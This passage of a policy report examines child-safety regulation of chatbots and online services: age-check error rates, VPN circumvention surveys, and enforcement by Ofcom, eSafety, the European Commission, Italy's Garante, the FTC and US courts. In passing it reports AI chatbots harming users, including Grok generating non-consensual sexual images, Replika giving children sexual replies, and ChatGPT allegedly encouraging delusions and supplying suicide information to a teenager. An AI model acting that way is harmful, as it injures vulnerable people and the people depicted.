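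Ofcom has studied age inference on a much larger scale. It asked four social media services that infer age from behaviour how many users they were treating as children, and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in, which may explain part of the gap, but Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a large share of their child users. None of the four services was a chatbot. Lueks and colleagues think chatbot companies probably hold enough data to try to infer users' ages, but doubt that behaviour can distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

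### What errors mean for a million users

An age check that sounds accurate can still wrongly flag many adults, because most users are adults. If a hypothetical chatbot had a million users, 10% of them minors, a check that caught 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would flag 45,000 adults.

| Invented example | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
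| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

A third of the people flagged are adults, and 10,000 minors still get the adult version. A 10% share of minors is plausible. Ofcom found that 81% of British children online and 64% of adults had recently used a chatbot, which would make minors very roughly 15% of users there.

Suppose the company made the check more cautious, so that it caught 98% of minors but flagged 20% of adults. The check would then protect 8,000 more minors and misclassify 135,000 more adults, or about 17 adults for each additional minor.

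Rechecking the misclassified adults would cost very little. The services Ofcom studied typically paid an outside company about six pence per check, and no estimate exceeded 30 pence. At six pence, 45,000 checks would cost £2,700. Losing adults who give up or leave in annoyance costs more. Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites fell sharply after those sites introduced checks, and some sites without checks gained visitors.

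These errors give companies a reason to offer everyone the protected version, which California's new law allows. A company that did this would miss no minors, collect no documents and have no mistakes to correct. But all 900,000 adults would lose whatever it withholds from children. Many might accept losing sexual role play, but they would probably object to losing violent fiction or the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. An adult who wanted to talk frankly about suicidal thoughts might get only a crisis line.

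A company can also make the protected version the default and let adults leave it by proving their age. If a fifth of the adults wanted to leave, 180,000 people would have to take a check, four times as many as the prediction system wrongly flagged. If the check mainly unlocked sexual content, asking to take it would also suggest that the person wanted that content. The default protects more children without requiring the company to guess users' ages, but it burdens more adults.

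### Finding out where a user is

Every connection to a website comes from an internet address. Internet providers hold blocks of these addresses, and commercial databases record the country where each block seems to be in use. The chatbot company looks up the user's address and applies that country's rules. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the company learns little new about them, but a travelling phone or a multinational's office network can appear to be in the wrong country.

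A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another computer, which passes it on. The website sees that computer's address, which may be abroad. Companies can compare addresses with lists of known VPN servers, but few seem to do so. *X-rated Compliance Theater* surveyed 154 adult sites and found only one that appeared to detect VPNs. Blocking every VPN would shut out people who use one for work or privacy.

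A VPN helps a child avoid restrictions only if the product is less restrictive in another country. A girl in Sydney who appears to be in Toronto gains nothing if the teen version is the same in both cities and the company still believes she is 15. Restrictions that are the same everywhere are therefore much harder to evade with a VPN than local ones. This may matter to a regulator, even though no law requires a company to change its product abroad.

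### VPN use after the British rules

Daily users of VPN apps in Britain doubled to about 1.5 million after the child-safety duties took effect in July 2025, then fell to 900,000 by November. These Ofcom figures, cited in BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), don't separate children from adults.

Surveys of children mostly suggest that adults caused the surge. *New research from Childnet* (Cawthorne, 2025) reports that 23% of young people said they had started using VPNs in the previous three months, much the same as the 21% who had started a year earlier. Internet Matters also found no rise, and only 16% of the children in its survey who had used a VPN said they had used it for restricted adult content. VPN Trust (2026), an industry group with an interest in a low figure, cites both organisations for the claim that only 1% or 2% of all children had used a VPN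 for such content.

BMG's larger survey is more compatible with a rise in VPN use among children. BMG questioned 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the British government in May 2026, and 26% had used a VPN. Of these users, 29% had started seven to twelve months earlier, a period that includes July 2025, while 23% had started in the full year before that. This would fit either a surge or the ordinary tendency of children to start using VPNs as they get older. Children also may not remember dates well.

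The survey's figures on frequency are hard to reconcile with the app count. About a third of the children who had used a VPN said they did so daily or almost daily. Among the country's nearly six million children of that age, that would be around half a million, but children are very unlikely to have made up more than half of Britain's 900,000 daily users. Some children probably exaggerated, and the app count would also miss VPNs built into browsers or home routers.

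Most children who used a VPN gave reasons other than avoiding age limits. Among the VPN users in BMG's survey, 30% wanted to keep their activity private and 22% wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. The second group made up 7% of all the children surveyed. Ofcom found a similar figure, with 5% of children having used a VPN for age-restricted content or features in six months. A parent paid for the VPN in 43% of cases.

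### Easier ways round a check

Children have simpler methods than a VPN. In BMG's survey, 39% said they had got past an age check at least once, mostly the weakest kinds, for example by giving a false date of birth. About 24% of all the children had pretended to be someone else, and 10% had changed their apparent location. A larger share, 53%, had deliberately picked a website, app or game to avoid a check, either because it had none or because its check looked easy.

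These figures may be too low because a parent usually started the survey and then handed the device to the child, as an expert pointed out in a comment published by the Science Media Centre. The expert added that children who never bypass a check still come across a good deal of harmful material.

An Ofcom study avoided the problem of self-reporting by tracking the devices of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, and 87% of the visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that checks turned many children away. Half of the children who visited these sites, or 4% of the whole panel, reached sites open to anyone, while the rest visited only sites with checks. One 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub tried 25 sites after it introduced checks. Only five children who visited pornography sites took part both before and after the rules took effect, so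 the study can illustrate this kind of switching between sites but not measure it precisely.

Companion apps could have the same problem. A week before the deadline, most of the chatbots that Reuters counted in Australia had taken no visible steps to meet it, so a child turned away by one app could have found another without changing her apparent location.

The Australian evidence on evasion mostly concerns social media. After the minimum age took effect, some under-16s kept old accounts and others opened new ones, neither of which necessarily requires a VPN. Castro (2026) argued in *Australia's social media ban* that VPNs were not why such measures were failing.

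### Age signals from phones and app stores

The newest approach moves the age check from the chatbot to the phone, whose operating system passes the user's age bracket to apps. Lueks and colleagues like this design because, if the check happens on the phone, no new company sees the user's face or documents. Service providers also find it easy to adopt, since they only have to act on the age bracket they receive.

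But the chatbot company can't tell whether the answer is true. A parent may set up a phone as their own and then give it to a child. Some systems also base the signal only on a stated age, so it is still self-declaration, though it looks more official.

Brazil already requires such age signals, and California's new chatbot law will rely on them from 2027. Germany has reformed its youth-protection law to make operating systems and app markets provide parental controls, but these can block an app without telling its maker the child's age. According to Lueks and colleagues, Apple has been experimenting with age checks in the iPhone's operating system. Ofcom plans to consider app-store protections in a report due by January 2027.

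These signals could extend the effect of one place's law to other countries. Apple and Google supply the operating systems for nearly all smartphones outside China. Once they have built a signal for Brazil and California, offering it elsewhere should take little extra work, and a chatbot company could then switch on its teen version in Lagos or Lima without building its own age check. But Apple and Google could also offer the signal only where the law requires it.

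The signal changes a company's legal position as well as its costs. Under California's law, a developer that receives it counts as knowing the user's age bracket. Eichen and Leong note that many other states' chatbot laws protect minors only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, that they are minors. A company that collected the signal across the United States might therefore owe new duties to children in those states too. A cautious company has a reason to extend its teen version to them, while a less scrupulous one has a reason not to ask for the signal outside California.

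Phones could also make it easier to limit a protection to one country. Lueks and colleagues point out that moving an Apple or Google account to another country is much harder than switching on a VPN. If an app relied on the account's country instead of an internet address, its maker could tell more reliably where users live, and could apply a restriction only in Australia with fewer Australian children getting around it.

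## The enforcement record in Britain and Australia

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had fined 11 companies more than £7 million under Britain's Online Safety Act and had collected £135,000, less than 2%. Oliver Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online safety work, gave the figures in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee. Most of the companies run pornography sites, and only one is known to offer an AI service. The others are a useful guide to how companion apps might behave because many of those apps are also small, based abroad and able to leave Britain by blocking British internet addresses.

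### Fines, payments and responses in Britain

The Act's first codes became enforceable in March 2025. By mid-October, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). By early 2026, it had investigated 30 companies and 96 sites, and 23 investigations were still open (Hoddinott and Storey, *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, LBC radio).

The table lists ten of the 11 fined companies, which together owe or have paid about £5.9 million. The sums include fines for failing to answer Ofcom's questions but leave out daily penalties.

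| Date of fine | Company | Business | Fine | Paid by 6 October 2026? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 and early 2026 | 4chan | Message board | £540,000 | No | Refused |
| Late 2025 | Itai Tech | AI "nudification" | £55,000 | Yes | Blocked Britain |
| December 2025 | AVS Group | Pornography | £1,050,000 | No | Added age checks |
| By early 2026 | Provider of Im.ge | File sharing | £20,000 | No | Not reported |
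| Early 2026 | Kick Online Entertainment | Pornography | £800,000 | No | Added age checks |
| February 2026 | 8579 LLC | Pornography | £1,400,000 | No | One site still lacked checks in February |
| 27 May 2026 | Youngtek Solutions | Pornography | £600,000 | No | Added age checks |
| 19 June 2026 | First Time Videos | Pornography | £80,000 | Almost certainly | Not reported |
| 9 July 2026 | Provider of Fapello | Pornography | £630,000 | No | Blocked Britain |
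| 4 September 2026 | Operator of Xgroovy | Pornography | £730,000 | No | Added age checks and blocked British addresses |

Griffiths says that two companies have paid but doesn't name them. One is Itai Tech, which Hoddinott and Storey identified as the only company that had paid at the time. Subtracting its £55,000 fine from the total paid leaves £80,000, the amount that Ofcom (2026) fined First Time Videos. So none of the companies that Ofcom fined £500,000 or more had paid.

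4chan is the only company in the table known to have refused outright. Ofcom first fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not handing over its risk assessment or details of its revenue, and threatened another £100 a day. Ofcom later fined it £520,000, and 4chan's lawyer said the company would not pay that either, according to the news article *Porn site fined £800,000 for not rolling out age checks*.

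Several of the others had changed their sites long before Ofcom fined them. Ofcom (2026) found that Youngtek's four sites had lacked adequate checks from 25 July to 22 September 2025, and fined the company eight months later. MLex reported in *Porn site operator fined £730,000 by UK regulator over age checks* (2026) that Xgroovy's breach ran from July to November 2025, ten months before its fine. The fines can't have caused these changes, though the prospect of being fined may have.

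8579 LLC moved more slowly. GMX (2026) reported that Ofcom gave the company until 23 February to add checks to its one remaining site, or face a penalty of £1,000 a day. Ofcom also ordered the company to supply a complete list of its sites, which suggests that the regulator wasn't sure it had found them all.

### Why so little money has come in

Ofcom must give a company at least 28 days to pay a fine. If the company doesn't pay, Ofcom can ask a British court to confirm the debt and then send bailiffs to seize the company's British assets. But Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that the nine companies it fined before July were all based abroad or did not say where they were based. Ofcom then has to find people or assets in another country, and a court there may not recognise the British judgment. To make enforcement harder, some companies have registered in places that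 reveal little about their owners, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026).

Ofcom has no such trouble with the industries it has regulated for longer. *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) records £47.1 million in penalties received in the year to March 2026, about 97% of it from postal and telecoms companies. The accounts also list £1.1 million under "Online Safety". Most of that must have come from fines under other rules, probably the older ones for video-sharing platforms, because Ofcom had collected only £135,000 under the Act itself by October.

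Outsiders struggled to find out even this much. In February, *Porn platforms' UK age-check fines spotlight questions over Ofcom's transparency* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted how little information there was about payment. In April, Ofcom declined to tell a member of the public how many fines companies had paid. In August, it refused to give another person even a rough total, citing a law that protects information about individual businesses. Seven weeks later, Griffiths gave the Lords a total.

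A more serious weakness is that Ofcom can't have a site blocked merely for not paying a fine. It can ask a court for what the Act calls business disruption measures, which make payment companies and advertisers drop a site or internet providers block it, but only if the site is still breaking its safety duties. A company that ignores the law for months, then adds age checks when Ofcom investigates, can leave its fine unpaid without risking a block.

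Suppose a small foreign site thinks there is a one in five chance that Ofcom will fine it £600,000, and expects to end up paying 2% of any fine. Ignoring the law would then cost it £2,400 on average. A typical age check costs six pence, so the same money would buy 40,000 checks, which a busy site might use up in days. The one in five chance is invented. The 2% is not, though it may rise as Ofcom pursues the debts. Still, Ofcom would have to collect a much larger share before the fines themselves gave such a site much reason to comply early.

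Griffiths has asked the Lords committee to consider letting Ofcom seek a block for non-payment alone. He also suggested orders against services that have left Britain but could easily return, orders that automatically cover copies of a blocked site, and a lower threshold for urgent cases. He wrote that even a temporary order currently requires nearly as much evidence as a full one.

### The AI cases: Itai Tech and Grok

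Itai Tech ran Undress.cc, a site that used AI to make fake nude pictures. Ofcom fined it £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for not answering questions. It paid both fines and blocked British users. The case was about children's access to the site, not the harm to the people in the pictures.

None of the ten companies in the table offers a companion chatbot. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* points out that many chatbots are partly or wholly outside the Act.

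The same limit has shaped the Grok investigation. Ofcom opened it on 12 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert (2026). The investigation therefore examines whether X, where users see one another's posts, protected them from what Grok produced.

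In February and March, Ofcom's researchers ran a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. A similar test could show whether a chatbot treats children differently from country to country, but Ofcom ran this one for a British investigation and made no comparison with other countries. Ofcom has not said what it found about Grok.

Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts with no proof of age could, in certain conditions, see pornography that should have been behind an age check. Ofcom said this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties towards child users, without deciding whether X had broken them. It kept the part of the case about illegal content, which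 includes sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent, so the case still covers children as possible victims.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described the October update as the start of a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom's own account was more cautious, saying that it was still gathering evidence. Nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, the step that lets a company respond before a final one. It planned another update before the end of the year. The News International also cited a Reuters investigation that found Grok still made sexualised pictures on request, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

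Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the regulator hadn't known what Grok did with nudification until it investigated (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). That is a fair defence of the early months, but it is less persuasive for a product that changes every few weeks, because people will be using a different version of Grok by the time Ofcom reaches a finding about January's.

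### Does opening an investigation bring compliance?

Ofcom has responded to complaints about unpaid fines by saying that it judges itself by what companies do. Suzanne Cater, its enforcement director, told LBC that penalties are only one tool, and Griffiths added that companies "will come into compliance" once Ofcom starts investigating them. The record partly supports them. The next table lists the fined companies and the cases in Ofcom's October 2025 update, except those with no reported response.

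| Measure | AI cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money imposed | £55,000 | About £7 million |
| Money collected | £55,000 | £80,000 |
| Added or improved safeguards | 1 (X, on pornography) | 7 |
| Left Britain | 1 | 6 |
| Refused | None | 1 |

Xgroovy counts here as having added safeguards, although it also blocked British IP addresses. Two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, also added safeguards when they began using software to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Four more file-sharing services and a suicide forum blocked British users instead.

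By this count, 15 of the 16 services took some action after Ofcom approached them. Enforcement has mostly succeeded in changing services, though it has almost completely failed to collect money. Changes in services are the more useful measure for a parent, but an imperfect one. Ofcom had a reason to announce its successes, most of its investigations were still open in early 2026, and some of the sites would probably have added checks anyway. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the ten most popular pornography sites all adopted them in response to the July 2025 deadline, when Ofcom had not yet fined anyone under the Act.

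In nearly half of the apparent successes, the service withdrew from the country. A block protects most British children from a site but doesn't make the site safer. It can also be easy to get around. The suicide forum showed blocked visitors advice on bypassing the block, and removed the advice only after Ofcom intervened again. Chub AI similarly suggested a VPN to blocked Australian visitors.

Besides complaining about the unpaid fines, critics have called Ofcom "slow" and "reactive", as the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted in September. In November its chair, Baroness Keeley, cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government drew up its original plan for the Act, replied that a lack of change might not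 mean failure if harms were multiplying, but he also said that the Act allowed more than Ofcom was willing to do (Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026)). Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped to shape the Act, observed that Ofcom had concentrated on the two things the law spells out, taking down illegal material and checking ages.

If Woods is right, rules about how a chatbot relates to a child may be hard to enforce. A regulator can see fairly quickly whether a site has an age check, but it needs much longer to establish whether a companion chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. A general duty also gives Ofcom little to cite in court. However, Woods thought it was too early to judge the Act because enforcement had barely begun.

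The disagreement arises partly because the evidence covers different services. Most of the fines concern small pornography sites, while much of what upsets children reaches them through social media. Ofcom could have persuaded all those sites to check ages without much changing the overall figure for children's exposure to harm.

Ofcom has recently begun investigating bigger companies. On 23 September it opened an investigation into Aylo, which operates Pornhub (CNA's *UK media regulator investigates Pornhub over age checks* (2026)). Aylo had introduced age checks in Britain and later blocked users there, so the case should test whether having a check is enough. On 6 October Ofcom began to examine whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)). The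 duty to assess these risks is an accountability rule, which applies whether or not children on Instagram are safe.

Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, since they have more to lose in Britain, but they are also more likely to fight. Cheshire said that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, though it was still engaging with the regulator. Cheshire also said that in one week of October, two people from Ofcom had faced 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X in court. Ofcom's difficulty with small companies is finding someone to pay, while with large ones it may be years of litigation, during which the company has time to change the product anyway.

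### eSafety's record with AI services and large platforms

eSafety has relied less on fines in its dealings with AI services. Its notices to companion apps only sought information, and eight of the nudify services it pursued had withdrawn or taken steps to comply by October 2026. Measured by services changed or withdrawn, this is a better result than Ofcom's, though eSafety chose a small group of targets that hardly anyone would defend.

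Australia's Federal Court has also imposed a penalty over AI-generated images, though on an individual rather than a company. In September 2025 it ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for publishing deepfake pornography of Australian women.

A chatbot company in Australia can ignore the code for months and still avoid the largest penalty by complying once eSafety directs it to. In Britain, the same company would owe a fine for those months. This makes the British system harsher for large companies, but the two systems have nearly the same effect on a small foreign company, which can comply when the regulator writes and will probably never pay the British fine.

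The larger platforms stayed in Australia after it introduced a minimum age for social media. They reported acting on 4.7 million accounts, which is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15 if there are roughly 1.9 million of them, so many children must have had several. Yet the early research implies that about six in ten under-16s who had an account before the minimum age took effect still had one afterwards.

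Large companies took visible steps to comply but did not comply fully, and they made changes only where the law required them. Ten months after the Australian age limit began, Cheshire told MPs that more than 80% of British children aged 11 to 16 used social media. If that figure is correct, the platforms are unlikely to have extended the Australian rule to Britain.

### Pressure through app stores and search engines

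Just before the March deadline for chatbots, eSafety warned that it might act against app stores and search engines that gave access to services breaking the code. This approach lets the regulator deal with a few companies instead of hundreds. A companion app may have seven employees and no office in Australia, but most of its users find it through Apple or Google, which have large Australian businesses and their own duties under the codes. Both companies would lose far more by ignoring eSafety than by removing one app.

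Removing a service from app stores or search results does not fully block access to it. When a store removes an app, the app's website can stay open, and people who have already installed the app can usually keep using it. People who know a website's address can still reach it after a search engine hides it. Removal is also poorly suited to general assistants, since removing ChatGPT from an app store would take it from millions of adults as well.

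eSafety's new power to order stores and search engines to remove nudify apps is too recent to have a record. Britain's business disruption measures also work through other companies, but Ofcom has to persuade a court first, and Griffiths concedes that this isn't particularly quick.

An app store's decision can affect far more countries than a regulator's. Ofcom acknowledges that neither it nor a British court can use these measures to shut a site down worldwide, whereas Apple removed Talkie from its store in every country. If pressure from eSafety led Apple to do the same with another app, children in countries with no chatbot law might lose access to it too. But Apple could instead remove the app only from its Australian store, which is all an Australian order would require.

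### Changes outside the regulator's country

The British Act doesn't require companies to protect anyone outside Britain, and Ofcom has treated blocking British users as a reason to close a case. It ended its investigations into the four file-sharing services that did this, though it continues to monitor them. The blocks did not benefit the services' users in other countries.

Most of the changes made by companies that stayed look local. The order to 8579 LLC concerned checks on British visitors. X's promises in May 2026 about illegal hate and terrorist material, which were separate from the Grok case, applied to British users. Ofcom (2026) said that meeting the targets would give those users some of the strongest protections on X anywhere in the world, which suggests that X was not doing the same for everybody.

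The two file-sharing services that began scanning for child abuse images are the most likely exception. Ofcom doesn't say where the scanning applies, but people in Britain can download a file that somebody uploaded in Brazil, so scanning only British uploads would miss most of the danger. When a service deletes such a file, it removes it for users everywhere. A company can limit an age check to British visitors much more easily, because the check controls who can see the material without removing it.

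The best candidate for a global change to an AI product caused by British enforcement is X's worldwide limit on Grok's editing of pictures of real people, which X announced two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. But the scandal was international, and Britain's data protection regulator and authorities abroad were also investigating, so X might well have acted without Ofcom.

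## The enforcement record in Europe and the United States

By 6 November 2026, the European Commission had fined three companies under the Digital Services Act (DSA): X (€120 million), the Chinese shopping site Temu (€200 million) and its rival AliExpress (€550 million). None of the fines concerned children or AI. The X case was partly about blue checkmarks that could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge.

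### Children's cases under the Digital Services Act

The next table lists the main cases involving children or AI features. In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its objections, and the company can respond before a final decision.

| Service | Subject | Opened | Stage by 6 November 2026 | Time to that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design, children's privacy, harmful "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 | 24 months to the first |
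| TikTok Lite | Rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Instagram and Facebook | Users under 13, addictive design | May 2024 | Preliminary findings in April and July 2026 | 23 months to the first |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | Children's access to pornography | May 2025 | Preliminary findings, March 2026 | 10 months |
| Grok on X | Sexual images and other risks | January 2026 | Under investigation | No finding after 9 months |
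| Snapchat | Grooming, criminal recruitment, age checks | March 2026 | Under investigation | No finding after 7 months |

The three cases that ended in fines took 19 to 28 months. The main TikTok case and the one against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, have already lasted longer. It is probably easier to show that a shop sells illegal goods than that an app's design harms a child's mental health.

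The pornography cases moved faster, perhaps because the fault was easy to see. All four sites let visitors in after a single click to confirm that they were over 18 (European Commission, 2026).

The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, which gave users points for watching videos. The Commission feared that this would encourage compulsive use, especially among children, and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok stopped it in the EU within two days and later promised never to bring it back there, but the promise did not cover other countries.

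The November finding against TikTok may matter most for chatbots. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission objects to the repeated recommendation of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image, even though a single video might be harmless. Dependence on a chatbot can build up in the same way, so a final decision against TikTok would give the Commission a precedent for chatbot cases. By early November, the Commission had designated ChatGPT but taken no other action against it, and ChatGPT's extra duties had not yet begun.

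### The Grok investigation

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, twelve days after X placed worldwide limits on Grok's editing of real people's pictures. The case therefore can't have caused that change, although the prospect of one might have. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, and whether it should have sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so.

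Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Act assessed Grok. She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Vergnolle writes that Grok made and X spread at least 23,000 such images.

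Vergnolle also found that X's reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access. That approach would not cover children who never use X but appear in photographs that its users alter.

She was still treating the case as undecided on 3 December. If it takes as long as the cases that ended in fines, a decision will come between August 2027 and May 2028.

### What auditors accepted as proof of age

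The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked three duties, using the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. One of the duties is a ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor.

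For Facebook and Instagram, the accounting firm EY took "reasonable certainty" about a user's age to mean the age the user had stated. A 13-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old therefore counts as an adult, and the audit does not test for false ages. EY also audited YouTube and reported confirming "with reasonable accuracy" that the service sorted minors from adults, but it published no method or error rate. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating it.

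EY's reading is easier to defend than it sounds, because the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, and Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors. But on that reading, the audit provides very little information about how many children Meta fails to identify. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had no effective check on children under 13 who gave a false birth date, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of DSA* (2026). The Commission called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", according to Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). EY's conclusion and the Commission's concern different duties, so they don't strictly conflict, but a parent who had read only the audit would have been badly misled.

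Solarova and colleagues noticed an incentive not to admit gaps in verification. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor said it couldn't verify something, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without published statistics. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests. These were the first audits of their kind, covering August 2023 to June 2024.

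To fix this, they propose simulating users and recording how the system responds, much like the matched-account audit of chatbots described earlier. Laws that require chatbot audits, such as California's from July 2027, could have the same problem if auditors only check that a company has a policy and follows it on paper.

### Italy's actions against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's Garante acted against a companion app before most legislatures had considered such apps. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika had no age check, and the Garante objected that it gave children sexually inappropriate replies. Luka added an age gate, and that June the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met certain conditions. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using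 people's data and that the newer age check was still deficient.

Italy's Garante issued its first order against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with the age declaration described in the first section. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, for reasons including the missing age check, the use of personal data for training and a failure to report a data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and appealed. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

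OpenAI's figure implies that it earned less than €1 million in Italy during that period. Leaving the country would not have cancelled a fine for past conduct, and Italy was worth far more to OpenAI in future revenue than it had been in early 2023. OpenAI therefore had reason to stay, even though a rule that expensive should drive a company out according to the cost formulas.

Some of the safeguards that followed these actions applied more widely than others. ChatGPT's age declaration was for Italian users, as is the compulsory check that OpenAI now runs in Italy. That check was in force months after the reported annulment, so it evidently didn't depend on the fine. In the same weeks of 2023, OpenAI also introduced a form that let users across the EU object to the use of their personal data in training. This is consistent with the GDPR, which gives all of them the right to object.

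Replika's change went furthest. Around the time of Italy's ban, Luka removed erotic role play for users everywhere, including adults, many of whom protested. In March 2023 it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The timing suggests that the ban played a part, but Luka also had to consider app stores and its reputation. If the ban was the cause, one country's regulator changed a companion app worldwide, and customer protests got part of the change reversed within weeks.

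Italy now has less freedom to take such action against OpenAI, because the company set up its European headquarters in Ireland in early 2024. That made the Irish regulator its main supervisor under the GDPR, and the Garante passed its file to that regulator when it announced the fine.

### Federal and state authorities in America

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement and enforce their age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing any of the companies of breaking the law.

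The agency's 2026 inquiry is more threatening. The agency has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could force changes to how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law, and the inquiry covers much more than children's safety. But a change to a model's design would be hard to confine to one country.

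States have gone further and sued AI companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had endangered children. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

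These suits rely largely on general laws against deceiving consumers, so a state doesn't need a chatbot statute to bring one. The suits also make a company's publicity a legal risk. If OpenAI describes its teen version as safe and it proves unsafe, a state can use that description as evidence against the company.

### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and had drawn her son into a sexual and emotional relationship that led to his death. Character.AI mainly argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' replies as speech. Google argued that it was a separate company and had not made the app.

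In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, though she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. She also accepted that the app could count as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

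This ruling addressed only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, and no jury ever decided whether they were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlements therefore leave no finding about what caused the deaths and no public amount that another company could use to estimate its risk.

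Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his parents and gave him information about suicide, and that OpenAI released the model after too little safety testing. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. In a later version, they alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards.

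OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer that November, it said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms by bypassing its safeguards and using it without a parent's consent. The breach of terms is a weak defence against the design claim, since OpenAI wasn't checking ages at the time. The causation argument is stronger, because a court has to decide what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently. Both accounts are claims by parties to the case, not findings.

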